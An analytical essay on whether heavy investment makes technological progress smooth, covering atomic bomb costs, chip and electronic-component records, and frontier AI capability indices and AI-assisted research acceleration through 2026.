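AI Impacts also examined the cost of explosive power, because some theories of smooth progress make stronger predictions about value for money than about power per kilogram. Its estimates, in 2014 dollars, are:

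| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, including the whole project | $111,000 |
| US weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

On these figures, the first atomic bombs were no cheaper than conventional explosives for the same explosive power, although later ones were much cheaper. The evidence is weak. The $16,800 estimate relies on an anecdote that the pilot who dropped Fat Man said it cost about $25 million, and Wellerstein says nobody really kept track of such costs. The prices for conventional explosives exclude the rest of the bomb. AI Impacts also treats Brookings' $20 billion total as 2014 dollars, but it is in 1996 dollars, so the figure for the whole project should be higher.

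Tons of TNT are also a poor measure of destruction. Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2026) gives extra weight to smaller warheads because they do more damage for their yield. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the yield to the power of two-thirds, so one 20,000-ton explosion destroys about as much area as 740 well-spaced one-ton explosions. Measured by area destroyed, the first atomic bombs look even more expensive, though one aircraft could deliver each of them. In March 1945, about 280 bombers carrying conventional weapons burned nearly 16 square miles of Tokyo, more than three times the area destroyed at Hiroshima.

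Grace suggests that the government may have kept paying for faster development until the bomb was only about as cost-effective as older weapons. If so, the rush made the first bombs unusually expensive, which hid a jump in cost-effectiveness. The lack of a visible jump would then be poor evidence that research effort had made progress gradual.

### The outer limit of what is plausible

In the discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano called nuclear weapons "the outer limit of what looks plausible" as a precedent for AI. He had in mind a case where someone could spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive strategic advantage. He thought it was no coincidence that the bomb came from a country that was practically outspending the rest of the world on weapons, but then corrected the American share of munitions spending to about 35 percent. He put the bomb project at a couple of percent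 of total munitions spending.

Harrison's table suggests that the correction was about right. The United States produced 39 percent of the six listed countries' munitions between 1940 and 1944, and 45 percent in 1944 alone.

Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano would dismiss the atomic bomb as well. He said that it arguably didn't change the outcome of the war, and that Japan surrendered because it believed the United States could drop a bomb every week. He was sure some graph would make nuclear weapons look like business as usual, especially one showing destruction per dollar for the whole arms industry.

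A graph of explosive tonnage against spending would make the first nuclear weapons look ordinary. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki released the equivalent of 36,000 tons of TNT, while American aircraft dropped roughly two million tons of conventional bombs during the war. The Manhattan Project therefore added about 2 percent to the tonnage for a little under 2 percent of the munitions budget. But a general in 1945 could have learned almost nothing from this graph about what a war in 1960 would be like. Yudkowsky's complaint about such graphs is fair when people choose a metric after seeing the result. It applies less to cost-effectiveness, which buyers of weapons have an obvious reason to care about in advance.

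Christiano's point about spending explains who built the bomb first much better than it explains the jump in explosive power. A country with a huge arms budget could afford a $2 billion gamble, but the Soviet Union, which made 17 percent of the six countries' munitions in 1944, had an equally powerful bomb four years after the United States. Several rival Manhattan Projects would probably have produced the first bomb sooner, but it would have been just as far ahead of TNT.

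## Computer chips and electronic components

The Manhattan Project was an enormous effort that lasted a few years and had one sponsor. In the chip industry, dozens of firms have spent heavily for more than half a century, competing to fit more transistors (tiny electronic switches) onto a chip. If heavy investment makes progress smooth in any industry, it should do so in this one.

### Moore's law

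Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, proposed in 1965 that the density of chips doubles every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years, and an 18-month version is also popular. Sood, James and colleagues (2012) point out in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* that over ten years, doubling every year gives more than a thousandfold improvement, while doubling every 18 months gives only about a hundredfold. They warn that such a flexible law makes hindsight bias easy. Still, the two-year version has described transistor counts well since 1971.

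Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated how much research this took. They divided the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the average wage of highly skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money could pay for. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7 percent a year. Other ways of counting the whole industry's research give increases of 8-fold to 26-fold.

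Bloom and colleagues assumed that progress was smooth rather than testing it. They used a constant growth rate of 35 percent a year (41 percent with compounding) because the points on a well-known graph lie close to a straight line. The graph covers a more than millionfold increase, so a chip at two or three times the trend would hardly stand out. A ten-year jump would be easy to see, because it would put a chip at 32 times the trend.

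In percentage terms, a researcher in 2014 achieved about an eighteenth as much as one in 1971. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* treats this sort of decline as unsurprising, because going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density is a far bigger change than going from one to two. That is fair if progress is measured in transistors added. Doubling every two years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million over those 43 years. With 18 times as many researchers, each added roughly 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip as a researcher did in 1971.

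On either view, the industry kept up its percentage growth while steadily increasing its research. The growth may therefore have been smooth partly because research increased smoothly, and we can't tell from the record what an abrupt change in spending would have done.

A surge big enough to cause a jump would have been extremely expensive. Suppose that progress depended only on cumulative research, which had been growing by 7 percent a year. To fit eleven years of progress into one, the industry would have had to spend more on research in that year than in its entire history, or about 16 times its normal budget for the year. Even this estimate is probably too low, because Bloom and colleagues suggest that a sudden doubling of research could lose more to duplicated work and less talented recruits than a gradual one.

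### Fast fields have a higher bar

The ten-year standard is much harder to meet in a fast field than in a slow one:

| Metric | Usual pace | Lead over the trend needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Doubles every 2 years | 32 times |
| US crop yields | 1.5 percent a year | 16 percent |
| Conventional explosives | Doubles every 500 years | 1.4 percent |

The rate for crops is Bloom and colleagues' average for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat since 1960. The rate for explosives is the rough one used earlier for the atomic bomb.

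Heavy effort can therefore reduce the number of jumps just by speeding up a field, even if its advances are as uneven as before in percentage terms. If a new chip design had four times as many transistors as the trend predicted, it would be only four years ahead. An error of four years is small for someone forecasting the next few decades of computing, but a four-year lead could ruin a company that sells the old design.

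### A breakthrough without a visible break

In a list of 50 technologies, Sempere marked the transistor as a possible big jump, probably because of the MOSFET. This type of transistor, invented in 1959, is now used in almost all computer chips. One person replied that early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than existing transistors, and that their advantages took decades of further work to appear. Another pointed to the economist William Nordhaus's 2007 figures on how much computing a dollar buys, in which the rate of improvement hardly changed around 1959.

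The lack of a break in that year is weak evidence, since nobody was building computers out of MOSFETs yet. A better test would use the years when MOSFET chips replaced older ones. But the slow start fits Christiano's expectation that new methods usually begin worse than the ones they replace.

### Steps in individual components

Progress looks much less smooth in the components sold to makers of electronic devices. For *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, Kenzi M'Hamdi and Dawoon Jeong assembled about 1.74 million product records from the catalogues of two distributors, DigiKey and Mouser. They chose 29 numerical attributes by hand, such as the clock speed of memory chips, to study closely.

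For each attribute, they found the level that only the best 1 percent of products reached in each year. The frontier is the best such level so far. An advance is an increase in the frontier by a factor of more than about 1.26 (0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). Advances in consecutive years count as one episode.

Under this definition, a frontier that rose by a steady 20 percent a year would never produce an advance. One that rose by 41 percent a year, like transistor counts, would produce an advance every year, forming a single episode that lasted for decades. M'Hamdi and Jeong instead found that 49 of 63 episodes (77.8 percent) lasted only one observed year.

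They also looked at three-year windows that begin with an advance, and calculated how much of the total gain came first:

first share = g₁ ÷ (g₁ + g₂ + g₃)

Here g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the yearly gains on the logarithmic scale. Perfectly even progress would give a share of one third, but the average over 73 windows was 79.3 percent. For example, a frontier that doubled in the first year and rose another 20 percent over the next two would have a share of about 79 percent.

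The result for episodes doesn't depend much on the threshold. With thresholds from 0.05 to 0.30 (a factor of about 1.12 to 2), between 72 and 83 percent of episodes lasted one year. At 0.40, a factor of about 2.5, all 18 remaining episodes lasted one year. Some attributes didn't move in obvious steps, though. Memory clock speeds rose more gradually, and the output current of one type of voltage regulator hardly rose at all.

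### How uneven is that?

These percentages are less striking than they seem, because infrequent events usually happen in isolation. In a wider sample of 204 attributes, 270 of 2,449 yearly observations (11 percent) contained an advance. If advances came at random at that rate, another would follow in the next year only 11 percent of the time, so 89 percent of episodes would last one year. If the advances were also equal in size, with no smaller gains between them, the first would supply about 89 percent of the gain in an average window.

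Both figures are higher than the ones M'Hamdi and Jeong found. The comparison is rough, because the 29 attributes may have had advances more often than the wider sample, but it suggests that the advances were, if anything, less isolated than random ones would be. M'Hamdi and Jeong say that establishing a special mechanism behind the steps requires comparing them with models of smooth progress and of rare events.

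Defining the frontier as the best level reached so far also creates some of the steps. Suppose the level reached by the best 1 percent of products is 100, 95, 90 and 130 in four successive years, as different products come on sale. The best level so far is then 100, 100, 100 and 130, which looks like a long wait followed by a leap. Any list of records has this property, including the ones for ships and superconductors.

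Missing data can have a similar effect. M'Hamdi and Jeong skip years with fewer than 40 usable records for an attribute, so a gain that appears in one year may have built up over several. Park and Magee raised the same problem with earlier claims of sudden progress. The catalogue dates are also uncertain, because nobody has checked that they all match the year a product first went on sale.

Even a real step may be much too small to count as a jump. A 1.26-fold advance equals only eight months of normal progress in transistor counts. It would be a ten-year jump only if the attribute had been improving by about 2 percent a year or less. If an attribute improved in one such step every nine years, AI Impacts would find no jumps using its method, because each step would return the attribute to its long-run trend.

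The study's biggest limitation as a test of the smoothing claim is that it doesn't measure effort. Electronics as a whole receives huge investment, but a particular attribute may not improve because nobody is paying to improve it. M'Hamdi and Jeong suggest that while one attribute isn't improving, companies may be working on another or on a new application. The steps could therefore be evidence that heavy effort doesn't smooth progress, or that much of the effort went into other things.

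Their forecasts include some indicators of competition, such as how many manufacturers make the leading products. Adding 20 of these to a model based on the frontier's own history made its predictions of the next advance worse in 15 of 19 test years. Competition may still matter, because the models were trained on few advances and the number of manufacturers is a poor measure of how much each spends on research.

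### Do rivals make the steps smaller?

In 2005, Sood and Tellis found steps in the performance of 14 technologies from four markets. The steps didn't fit the single S-curve that many theorists had expected, with slow progress at first, then fast progress, then slow progress again.

Sood and colleagues later turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait, which predicts how large the next improvement will be and how long it will take to arrive. To test it, they withheld the last five years of data on 25 technologies in six markets, including printers, computer monitors and car batteries. The model predicted those years better than the traditional smooth curves did. Moore's law didn't hold for every technology even within a single market.

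They also found that as the number of rival technologies (such as plasma and liquid-crystal displays) increased, performance improved in smaller steps with longer waits between them. This is one of the few direct tests of how competition affects the size and timing of improvements.

The longer waits count against the smoothing claim, even though each step is smaller in percentage terms, because they make progress more uneven when it is measured in years. If a technology improves by 10 percent every two years, each step is worth two years of progress, whereas if it improves by 5 percent every four years, each step is worth four.

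The waits may be longer because a market's supply of money, researchers and laboratories is fairly fixed in the short term, so each extra technology leaves less for the others. If so, the finding shows the effect of dividing effort, not of increasing it. This fits protein structure prediction, where effort was split among about a hundred small groups, which let one large team get far ahead.

### Smooth totals from uneven parts

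A smooth record for chips is consistent with uneven records for components. If an attribute improves by 26 percent about once every nine years and otherwise stands still, the standard deviation of its yearly progress is nearly three times the average. For the combined progress of 100 such attributes with independent timing, the standard deviation is only 28 percent of the average, as the averaging formula predicts.

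Broad measures of computing combine many improvements, so one important idea can have only a modest effect on the total. Even the density of magnetic storage, a fairly narrow measure, depended partly on advances in semiconductors, fibre optics and microelectronics, according to Sood and colleagues. Park and Magee use the pattern of patent citations to look for a well-known breakthrough in magnetic storage, a new kind of sensor for reading disks. They think performance data are a poor guide to when such breakthroughs happen.

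New components also take time to reach devices. For a typical attribute in M'Hamdi and Jeong's study, only 1.46 percent of product records came within about 25 percent of the frontier. These records are catalogue entries, not sales, but they suggest that most products don't need the best available part. The cost of switching may be one reason. In one of the study's made-up examples, redesigning a device costs $100,000, which adds $10 to each device if a company makes 10,000, but only 10 cents if it makes a million. A sudden improvement in a component could therefore spread gradually, as one manufacturer after another finds it worth the expense.

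Chips may stay on trend partly because companies aim for it, as well as because of averaging. Moore suggested in 2003 that his law had become a target, and that companies invested heavily to reach the predicted performance before their rivals. A company that plans its products around a schedule has less reason to attempt something 32 times better. But this can't explain why the cost of computing was already falling steadily in 1959, six years before Moore proposed the law.

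### When one part limits the rest

Averaging works less well when a product depends on its weakest part. Suppose one part of a machine limits its speed to 100 units and the other parts could manage 110. Doubling the speed of the slow part would make the machine only 10 percent faster. If the other parts could already manage 200, the same improvement would double the machine's speed. A sudden advance in one part can therefore have little effect on the whole machine or its full effect, depending on how fast the other parts already are.

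Sood and colleagues cite an example of the first kind from the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg. High-speed steel made better cutting tools possible, but engineers had to build sturdier and more adaptable machines to drive them before factories could get the full benefit. The steel may have been a sudden advance, but factories gained from it only as fast as the machines improved.

In a competitive industry, parts probably don't often get far ahead of the product they belong to. A chip maker earns little from a component that the rest of the chip can't keep up with, so it has good reason to improve whatever is holding the chip back. A part is more likely to get far ahead when another market pays for it, as armies and racing pilots paid for fast aircraft before any aircraft could cross the Atlantic. If this is right, smooth progress in chips depends both on the number of parts and on people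 trying to improve the whole product.

AI Impacts remarked that the physics-related trends in its survey were not especially jumpy. If single attributes move in steps while broad totals are smooth, one might expect these trends to be among the jumpiest, since each usually follows a single property.

The survey's other results only partly fit averaging. Technical features had more jumps per trend than broader measures of product performance, as averaging would predict. But product features had far more jumps than both, which averaging does not explain, because a ship's length is no more a single attribute than a lamp's brightness.

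How often people try to beat a record may explain more of that difference. Electronics companies bring out new products every year, so even a large improvement usually comes soon after the previous product. After the Great Eastern, four decades passed before anyone built a longer ship.

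## Frontier AI from 2020 to 2026

Chip makers increased their research by about 7 percent a year for four decades. Anthropic and OpenAI, which build some of the most capable AI systems, have been increasing their spending on computing power by more than 7 percent a month. Their field is a test of whether heavy investment keeps progress smooth even when the investment is growing this fast.

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI estimates that this spending grows fourfold each year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The money pays for serving customers as well as training new models.

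The largest sums come from four American companies that own data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025. After their first-quarter results, they planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up 77 percent, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The total is probably higher now, because Amazon has since raised its plan.

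Companies keep buying computing power because adding more of it has worked before. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). GPT-2 produced mostly incoherent text, but GPT-3 could hold a conversation and write code.

### A broad measure of AI progress

Single tests rarely last long enough to show a trend, because AI models tend to reach the top score within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many tests into one scale. It uses the same kind of curve that turns a gap in Elo ratings into an expected score:

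expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is the test's slope, or how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model scores 50 percent when C equals D. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the test results, according to its *Methodology*. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 150.

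On this scale GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Much of the rise came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by about 14 points a year since the first one appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the pace increased in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

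Progress since then has been steady. Thirteen models set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and each was within about eight weeks of a straight-line trend. The close fit is partly automatic, because the line was fitted to those same models. But GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the line was fitted, was only about six weeks ahead of it.

Competition probably helped make progress smooth. OpenAI set ten of the thirteen records, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, overtook OpenAI's first two reasoning models in a little over four months. A new record came every seven or eight weeks on average, so each new product had only a recent record to beat, as in electronics.

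### The step in September 2024

The clearest departure from the earlier trend came on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. The record had risen from 126.2 to 130.0 in the 1.27 years between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 3.0 points a year. At that rate it would have reached 130.7 by the time o1-preview scored 135.8:

(135.8 − 130.7) ÷ 3.0 = 1.7 years ahead of trend

The result depends on the trend, as usual:

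| Earlier trend | Points per year | Prediction for 12 September 2024 | o1-preview (135.8) | o1-mini (136.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 130.7 | 1.7 years ahead | 2.0 years ahead |
| Line fitted to all older-style record models | 6.4 | 132.6 | 0.5 years ahead | 0.6 years ahead |

Neither trend is ideal. The first rises slowly because the record hardly moved for almost a year after GPT-4. The second uses models released as late as February 2025, so nobody could have drawn it in September 2024. The scores are also uncertain, and the 90 percent interval for o1-preview, 132.2 to 139.3, includes the second prediction. OpenAI's full o1 model removed most of the doubt three months later by scoring 142.7, well above the range for older-style models.

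This was a real step, but a small one when measured in years of progress. To be ten years ahead of even the slow trend, o1-preview would have needed a score of about 161, which no model reached until April 2026. At 14 points a year, a ten-year jump would take 140 points, more than three times the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. As with computer chips, progress is so fast that the ten-year test is very hard to pass, and the AI trend is less than four years old.

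The lead kept growing. GPT-6 Astra was about ten years ahead of the slow trend that ended in June 2024, but only about three and a half years ahead of the fitted line. By either measure, the lead built up over many releases from rival companies.

Every score except those of the two reference models can also change when Epoch AI adds data or revises its method. Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 points in one edition of the index to 153.1 in a later one. That difference equals about three weeks of progress at the current pace but nearly four months at the slow one. A point also has no natural size, unlike a tonne or a degree, so a straight line on this scale may curve on another.

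### Where the effort was aimed

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted later results on four measures of progress. For three measures, including the ECI, the best fit was two separate straight lines. Reasoning models started with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. This matches Grace's observation that jumps tend to accompany changes in the rate of progress.

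The three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Developers had targeted these subjects, partly because a computer can check the answers. That makes the subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their training on such tasks. There was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change. Still, the pattern suggests that aiming effort at a metric speeds up progress without preventing a sudden gain at the start.

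Matheus Popst, a commenter on an AI safety forum, thinks the acceleration may be temporary. He says the companies were rapidly expanding methods that are much more expensive to scale, and that they started from a very low level. If he is right, the September 2024 step came from a surge in spending on one method in a field that was already spending heavily. Total spending would not show this, just as it did not show the neglect of copper oxides.

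### From almost nothing to nearly everything

Progress on some individual tests looks abrupt. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, made a similar leap. The best score was about 5 percent when the set launched in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent fourteen months later.

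Some of this comes from measuring progress on a scale from 0 to 100. In the ECI formula, each extra point of capability multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, which depends on the benchmark's slope. For ARC-AGI, an older relative of ARC-AGI-3, the slope is 0.21, so a year of steady progress, or 14 points, multiplies the odds by about 19 and can take a score from 5 percent to 50. On WeirdML, where the slope is 0.08, the same progress takes a score from 5 percent to only 14.

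We can use this to estimate how much of each leap the shape of the curve explains. The table assumes that both new tests are as steep as ARC-AGI:

| Test and period | Starting score | Gain in ECI | Expected final score | Actual final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, March to July 2026 | 0.5% | 6.6 | 2% | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, July to September 2026 | 30.2% | 5.4 | 57% | 62.7% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, July 2025 to September 2026 | 5% | 19.5 | 76% | 97.6% |

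For ARC-AGI-3, the gains are between the models that held the scores.

For FrontierMath, the 19.5 points are the difference between GPT-6 Astra's rating of 167 and the 147.5 of OpenAI's o3-pro, the highest-rated model of July 2025. However, o3-pro may not have been the model that scored 5 percent.

The curve accounts for most of the rise on FrontierMath. Epoch AI also changed the problems in June 2026, when it published a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50. The corrections addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, and a wrong answer key can keep a score low however good the model is.

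The curve also accounts for most of the second rise on ARC-AGI-3, but almost none of the first. Even if ARC-AGI-3 has a steeper curve than the related benchmark, no single slope fits both periods. A slope of about 0.67 would explain the first rise, but would wrongly predict a score of about 94 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Something more sudden therefore seems to have happened between March and July.

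A plausible cause is that developers began directing effort at this kind of task. The test was new in March, and its very low scores made it an obvious target. Developers already had the computing power and training methods, so they could redirect a large existing effort to it, as DeepMind had done with Go. But there are no figures for how much anyone spent on this kind of task, so a real leap in ability remains possible.

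A model's score also depends on the software around it. ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software, which the foundation treats as the fair comparison. On the same day, it scored 99.9 percent with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The 37-point gap involved no change in the model's training.

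### Checking the 2021 forecasts

In 2021 Christiano expected heavy investment to produce smooth gains, and the ECI has so far changed much as he would have predicted. He said that a jump in spending from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year would move him towards Yudkowsky's view, but no such jump has happened. At 77 percent a year, the four big companies' capital investment would take about four years to grow tenfold. Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing tenfold every 20 months, but from a much smaller base.

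The smooth index is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it looks. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he said he expected world output to stay on trend until AI abruptly ended the world, because sudden changes don't show up in some broad measures. Both men expected a smooth record before that point, at least for measures of that kind.

Yudkowsky's account of investment has proved less accurate. He imagined that early systems would be too unimpressive to attract large sums, until an exciting result persuaded a company's board to "go all in and invest $100M on scaling the AI". At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, $100 million pays for about a day of computing power. Spending reached that level over several years, as rival companies released one useful model after another.

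His argument about thresholds is harder to check with an index of test scores. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. If a slightly better model meets that standard, its usefulness could rise sharply while its ECI score rises by only a few points.

DeepMind's narrower claim, that progress is smooth relative to inputs, depends on which inputs you count. If the relevant spending grows three- or fourfold a year, a gain of 14 ECI points a year is seven to nine points per doubling of spending. Epoch AI also finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The same progress is therefore smaller per doubling of agent capacity than per doubling of total computing capacity.

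### When AI does the research

The capacity to run agents matters because AI systems increasingly work on AI research. A company that makes its researchers twice as productive with their help has roughly doubled its research effort without hiring anyone, so payroll figures don't reflect the increase.

Forethought, a research organisation, modelled what would happen if AI systems did all of this research on a fixed amount of hardware. More efficient software would let a company run more automated researchers, which would then improve the software further. But the easiest improvements are made first, so each one takes more work than the last.

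A simplified version shows which force wins. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many automated researchers are available to do it:

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

Progress speeds up only if r is greater than 1. If the first doubling takes six months, the next two take about 4.2 and 3 months when r is 2, but 12 and 24 months when r is 0.5.

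Forethought thinks r is probably greater than 1, because software efficiency seems to have grown faster than the number of researchers. It estimates that efficiency doubles about every six months, midway between about eight months for training language models and about four for running them. Doubling times elsewhere range from 25 days for a program that plays the video game Dota to 15 months or more for image recognition. Nearly half of all families of algorithms have hardly improved in decades.

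Counting only researchers probably makes the estimate too optimistic, since those researchers also had rapidly growing amounts of computing power for their experiments. Forethought accepts that fixed hardware would limit experiments and that training each new model could take months, but it thinks more efficient software could shorten both the experiments and the training. It argues that ordinary improvements feeding back into research would be enough, without any single leap in ability.

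### Is it happening yet?

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

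The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other ways of analysing the data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster scaling of training compute. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

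Even a doubled pace is far from a jump. A company that doubles its pace gets one year further ahead of its old trend each year. To get ten years ahead in a single year, it would need eleven times its old pace.

Some of the acceleration may also reflect Anthropic catching up with other developers. On Epoch AI's public scores, Anthropic's top score rose by about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and then by about 22 points a year until June 2026. But Anthropic began the second period three points behind the record and ended it in the lead, while the record kept rising at its usual pace. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4.

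In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi grants that the public models alone could also be read as showing a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no other change in pace. He argues that the unreleased models METR examined rule this out.

Anthropic staff using its best internal model reported being about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. Such self-reports are unreliable, but they could be consistent with progress only doubling in speed. If AI made 55 percent of the work twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go about twice as fast. The remaining 45 percent would limit further gains until AI could speed that up too.

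Before METR published its findings, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. Popst points out in a comment that the 2024 acceleration came at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. Automated research therefore can't explain that earlier change, whatever its role in 2026.

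Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because they lack the information to plot Anthropic's progress against its research effort, counting the AI's work as part of that effort. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and could help other developers go faster.
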